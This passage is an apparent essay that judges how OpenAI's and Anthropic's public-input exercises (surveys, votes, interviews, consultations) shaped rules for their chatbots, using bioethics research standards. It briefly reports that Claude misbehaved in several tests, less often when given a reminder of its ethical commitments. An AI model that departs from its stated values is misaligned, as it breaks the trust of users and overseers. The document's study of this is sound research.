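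In *Setting standards for empirical bioethics research*, Dunn, Ives and colleagues (2018) reply that standards 1 to 3 define a kind of research rather than judge its quality. A study that only describes people's moral views falls outside the definition but may still be excellent. They say that integration can take place within a single study or across a programme of research. They also argue that the process was not circular, because participants debated the term "integration" at length and preferred it to alternatives such as "connection" and "co-existence". A researcher who thinks facts and values are inseparable can meet standard 4 by explaining that view.

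The reply about circularity is only partly convincing, because people who have agreed in advance to discuss integration are more likely to keep the concept than people who haven't. But this matters little when we assess a company, since even someone who thinks facts and values are inseparable has to explain why a particular survey supports a particular rule.

### Do the standards apply to companies?

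Ives and colleagues wrote for academics who plan studies, apply for funding and publish papers. But they define empirical bioethics research by its aims rather than by who does it, and they count making policies and rules as a form of practice. A company that surveys people to revise its chatbot's rules is using data to answer a practical normative question, so it can make the same mistakes as a bioethicist.

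Some of the standards don't suit companies well. A chatbot developer may not need a basic knowledge of bioethics (standard 14), though someone on the team should know the relevant ethics. Standards 13 to 15 are hard to apply because outsiders can rarely check what a company's staff know or how it trains them.

The fifteen standards also don't cover conflicts of interest or the authority to decide, both of which matter a great deal for companies. An academic who recommends an age rule for intensive care has to persuade a hospital to adopt it, whereas OpenAI can apply its own recommendation to everyone who uses its chatbot, and may profit from the result. The group considered a separate domain for research ethics but dropped it because widely accepted standards already existed. Those existing standards mainly protect people who take part in a study, not people who will live under the resulting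 rule. A company could therefore meet all fifteen standards and still lack the legitimacy to impose its rule, since a poll is not itself a democratic procedure.

### How OpenAI compared the public's views with its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

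Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, but did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI based the prompts on twelve principles from the February 2025 version of the Spec, including its rules on erotica and on manipulating people's political views. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses by their own preference. OpenAI had generated three of these to represent different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants also explained their rankings, and rated and wrote the criteria that later went into CoVal.

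OpenAI then gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, and had it rank the same responses accordingly. OpenAI calls this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

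The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a system that ranked the responses at random would reach 50%. GPT-5 Thinking might also match people's rankings without the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained it on data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influences how the model interprets the Spec. As a simple control, OpenAI could have the same model rank the responses without seeing the Spec. If agreement fell to 60%, we could be much more confident that the Spec itself fits what these people want, whereas a fall to only 79% would mean that the Spec explains almost none of the agreement.

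### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI used two procedures to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated procedure, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes. The Model Spec Ranker applied each draft, and OpenAI selected the drafts that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'.

In the other procedure, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, opposed it or didn't address it. The researcher could pick up points that the automated procedure missed. For example, in one conversation the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects this procedure to work poorly as the number of participants grows.

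The automated procedure selects drafts that better match participants' rankings, so it relies on the bridging premise that the Spec ought to agree with their preferences as closely as possible. If most participants had wanted the chatbot to help a manager avoid hiring women, the procedure would have favoured a draft that allowed this. OpenAI evidently accepts the premise only within limits, because its staff reviewed the proposals and rejected some that participants supported.

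The reviewers weighed participants' views against OpenAI's safety policy, changes it was already planning, and risks that the data couldn't show. They distinguished changes to the Spec's principles from clarifications of ambiguous wording where participants agreed with the principles. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the most important rules, which users and developers can't override.

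### What OpenAI adopted and refused

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group, according to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study. The new wording, in the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Under this rule, the chatbot may write a speech in favour of a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The old wording already suggested this distinction, so the change is a fairly small clarification.

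Participants also supported two changes that OpenAI did not make. OwnYourAI reports that many favoured political content tailored to its audience. OpenAI refused because this could allow people to target individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. This matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but the company postponed the change pending more research and product work. The October version still bars tailored persuasion, and it allows erotica only in specific contexts, such as medical or educational ones.

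OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the study with several improvements in the September 12, 2025 update. Most of that update concerned other matters, such as how far AI agents may act without a user's permission. The notes on later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, don't mention the study. They describe new guidance on mental health, teenage users and questions with false premises.

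The study therefore had little visible effect on the Spec. That doesn't make it a failure, since there was little to change if people already agreed with most of the document. But it does make it harder to tell how much influence the public had. If OpenAI had adopted a change that its staff initially opposed, that would be much better evidence of public influence than clarifications are.

### Assessing OpenAI's study

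OpenAI's study clearly has the practical, normative aim that standard 1 requires, and it makes some attempt at the integration that standard 2 requires. It does less well on standard 3, because OpenAI wanted to know how a chatbot should behave by default for everyone, but asked participants to rank responses according to their own preferences. Those preferences can differ from what participants think best for everyone, as they did in the surveys on self-driving cars. A man might enjoy a chatbot that agrees with his conspiracy theory and still think that chatbots in general shouldn't spread it. OpenAI could have asked participants to rank the responses twice, once for themselves and once as a rule for all users.

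On standard 4, OpenAI begins its account by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. That principle rules out one party deciding alone, but it doesn't establish how the participants' preferences bear on what the chatbot ought to do. They could be votes, evidence of what is right, or information about customers. The company would need a very good reason to overrule votes. It could freely disregard information about customers, but it shouldn't then claim that the rules have the public's authority.

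OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", but it doesn't make clear whether such questions have correct answers at all. If they don't, a survey can't be evidence of one. If they do but people disagree about them, a survey might be evidence, if we had reason to trust the respondents.

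OpenAI's description of how it drafted proposals meets much of standards 5 and 6. OpenAI explains both procedures, compares their strengths, and has released the data so that other researchers can try their own methods. It is also open about its choice in aggregation, which was to concentrate on preferences shared across the group and leave disagreements among participants for future work.

The internal review is much harder to follow. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, and that staff from many departments approve the final version. It doesn't say how much weight they gave to participants' views, or how strong public support would have to be to change a rule they wanted to keep. Oregon's health commissioners also used their own judgement to correct the results of a formula. Critics could compare Oregon's lists line by line, but they can't see how OpenAI's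 reviewers weighed the considerations behind the published outcome.

OpenAI is candid about the assumptions and limits of its methods, as standard 10 requires. It says the sample was small, the requirement to read English introduced bias, and its choice of prompts shaped the answers. Two other limits it lists are serious enough to count against standard 9, which requires the methods to fit the aim.

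Participants never had to weigh one principle against another. As OpenAI notes, they could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The same problem affects tailored persuasion. Someone who approves of a single tailored letter may not realise that a rule permitting it would also let a campaign send a million, each playing on a different reader's fears. OpenAI was right to take this into account, but it could also have explained the danger to participants and asked them again. If they had then withdrawn their support, OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored persuasion would have matched their considered judgement. Otherwise, OpenAI would have learned that it disagreed with the public about the danger, and would have had to argue its case.

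The other limit is that OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals. It inferred general rules from their rankings of particular responses, and such inferences can easily be wrong. Suppose a participant ranks a campaign speech above a refusal because the refusal is preachy. Her ranking doesn't mean she thinks chatbots should write campaign speeches, and she might have preferred a polite refusal to both. OpenAI accepts that it would have to ask people about the proposed change and its effects to be sure. It had already recruited about 1,000 people, so sending them the draft wording would have been a modest addition to the study.

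The ethical argument that standard 12 calls for appears mainly in the Spec. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for a candidate asks the chatbot to change his mind. He wants arguments tailored to him, and nobody is trying to manipulate him. The chatbot must still refuse to tailor its persuasion, but it may give him general arguments and relevant information. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. A critic can respond by asking, for instance, how often people would try this and whether preventing it justifies turning away every honest user. OpenAI needed an argument like this to justify overruling the participants, and the survey couldn't have supplied it.

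### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic put a more direct question to the public in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and they could add their own. The platform sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers kept the statements that had enough support in both. They reworded these as principles, trained a small language model on them, and compared it with a model trained on principles Anthropic had written.

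The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The stereotype result favours the public's principles only if we already think this kind of bias is wrong.

The experiment did better than OpenAI's study on standard 3, because participants voted on claims about what an AI *should* do, in words close to those the researchers then used in training. It also had a clear method for turning votes into principles, but the researchers gave little argument for it. If two groups that usually disagree both support a principle, the principle is less likely to come from a prejudice peculiar to one of them. But the groups could still share a prejudice, and the researchers relied on their own judgement to remove hateful statements.

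The method also leaves out the questions on which people most need an answer. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the public's principles included neither view. A chatbot still has to respond when someone asks about compulsory vaccination, and its developers can't use the vote to decide how.

The experiment had a small effect on the real Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle about respecting disability rights, taken from this research. Given how Oregon's respondents had rated life in a wheelchair, it is reassuring that a public exercise can also produce such a principle. But Anthropic decided which of the public's proposals to use, and it chose this one from a much longer list.

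### Opinions about AI and rules for AI

Anthropic's later exercises are far larger, but they mostly cover a different subject. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. It asked each person a set list of questions about what they wanted and didn't want from AI, then followed up on their answers. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%).

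The follow-up questions gave these interviews an advantage over a questionnaire. Many people first talked about productivity, but when asked what they hoped to gain from it, they talked about having more time for their families. The sample was much less satisfactory, because participants were active Claude users who had chosen to take part. The interviewer also asked about their hopes before their concerns, and some may have softened their criticism because the product they were criticising was asking the questions.

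Anthropic (2026) used a separate survey to reach people who don't use AI, the first in a series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and the results were weighted to match the population. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job losses, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 71% wanted the government to be involved in regulation.

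One test of whether an exercise could help to set an AI's behaviour is whether different answers might have led to a different rule. If voters in Collective Constitutional AI had rejected a principle, the researchers would have trained their model without it. If OpenAI's participants had ranked campaign speeches last, the company might have drafted a stricter rule about them. But if only 34% of Americans, instead of 64%, had worried about job losses, Anthropic might have chosen different research projects or recommended different policies to governments, and nothing would follow about how Claude should respond to a user who wants help automating a colleague's job.

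Most of what Anthropic learned from the interviews and the survey is descriptive in this sense. As Dunn and colleagues told Carter, descriptive research falls outside the definition of empirical bioethics, but that doesn't make it worse research. Criticising the survey for not integrating its results with an ethical argument would be unfair, because Anthropic didn't use it to reach a conclusion about how Claude should behave.

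The interviews are a less clear case. Anthropic says they give it a sense of what people want from AI, which "informs how we build Claude". Whether this requires an ethical argument depends on Cribb's question about the size of a piece of research. The interviews on their own don't need one, but if Anthropic builds Claude differently because of what users said, the project as a whole does. So far the company has mainly said that the interviews reinforced the importance of existing work and suggested new questions.

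The interviews would be a good starting point for such an argument. One South Korean user had a strained relationship with a friend, talked to Claude instead, and lost the friend. People who were excited about getting emotional support from AI also tended to worry about becoming too dependent on it. These answers reveal a moral problem, because a chatbot may give a lonely person what he asks for and leave him lonelier. We can't tell from them whether Claude should encourage him to call his friend or whether that would be patronising. To reach a rule, Anthropic would have to put that choice to people, hear their reasons, and defend an answer. It has announced a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time, which could provide some of the facts.

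In the American survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. To conclude from this that the companies shouldn't write their models' rules alone, one needs a bridging premise, perhaps that those with great power over others should answer to somebody those others trust. That premise is plausible, but the survey doesn't show whom the companies should answer to. Only 20% trusted the federal government with these decisions, and even independent experts had the trust of only 43%.

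### What influenced Claude's constitution?

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. They describe the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers for contributions and feedback. Anthropic published it in January 2026, before releasing the results of either the interviews or the survey. The survey report doesn't mention the constitution.

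According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company also sought feedback on the constitution's values from people in different fields and traditions when it wrote the document. It has since held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes that these "might inform" the constitution's content, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviour it tests. This is closer to what Davies and colleagues call consultation in bioethics than to what they call dialogue, because Anthropic listens to people and then draws its own conclusions.

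Discussions like these are good for finding ideas. In one session, scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic could test this idea without knowing how many people liked it. It gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several tests. The company is still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

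But that experiment was about getting Claude to keep to its values, not about which values it should have. When religious and secular groups disagree about a value, Anthropic has to choose between them or find a rule that both can accept. To assess that decision under standards 5 and 6, we would need to know what each group said, which passages Anthropic changed as a result, and why it rejected other suggestions. The company's post gives no such account. It says only that Anthropic doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. That rules out always siding with the same tradition, but the post doesn't explain how Anthropic decides instead.

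The table compares the exercises on the standards that matter most for setting an AI's behaviour.

| Exercise | Asked how AI should behave? (3) | Explained how answers lead to rules? (4–6) | Suitable method? (9) | Ethical argument? (12) | Stated effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | Indirectly, through personal preferences | Drafting well, internal review poorly | Partly, but without trade-offs or a check of the final wording | Some, mainly in the Spec | Clarifications in September 2025 |
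| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes | Method clear, justification thin | Yes for shared principles, no for disputes | Little | One principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Anthropic's interviews | Mostly no | No | Yes for finding problems, no for choosing rules | None needed for description | "Informs" how Anthropic builds Claude |
| Anthropic's survey of Americans | No | Not applicable | Yes for measuring US opinion about AI | None needed for description | None |
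| Anthropic's discussions with religious and cross-cultural groups | Yes | Very little | Yes for finding reasons, no for measuring support | Not published | Might inform the constitution |
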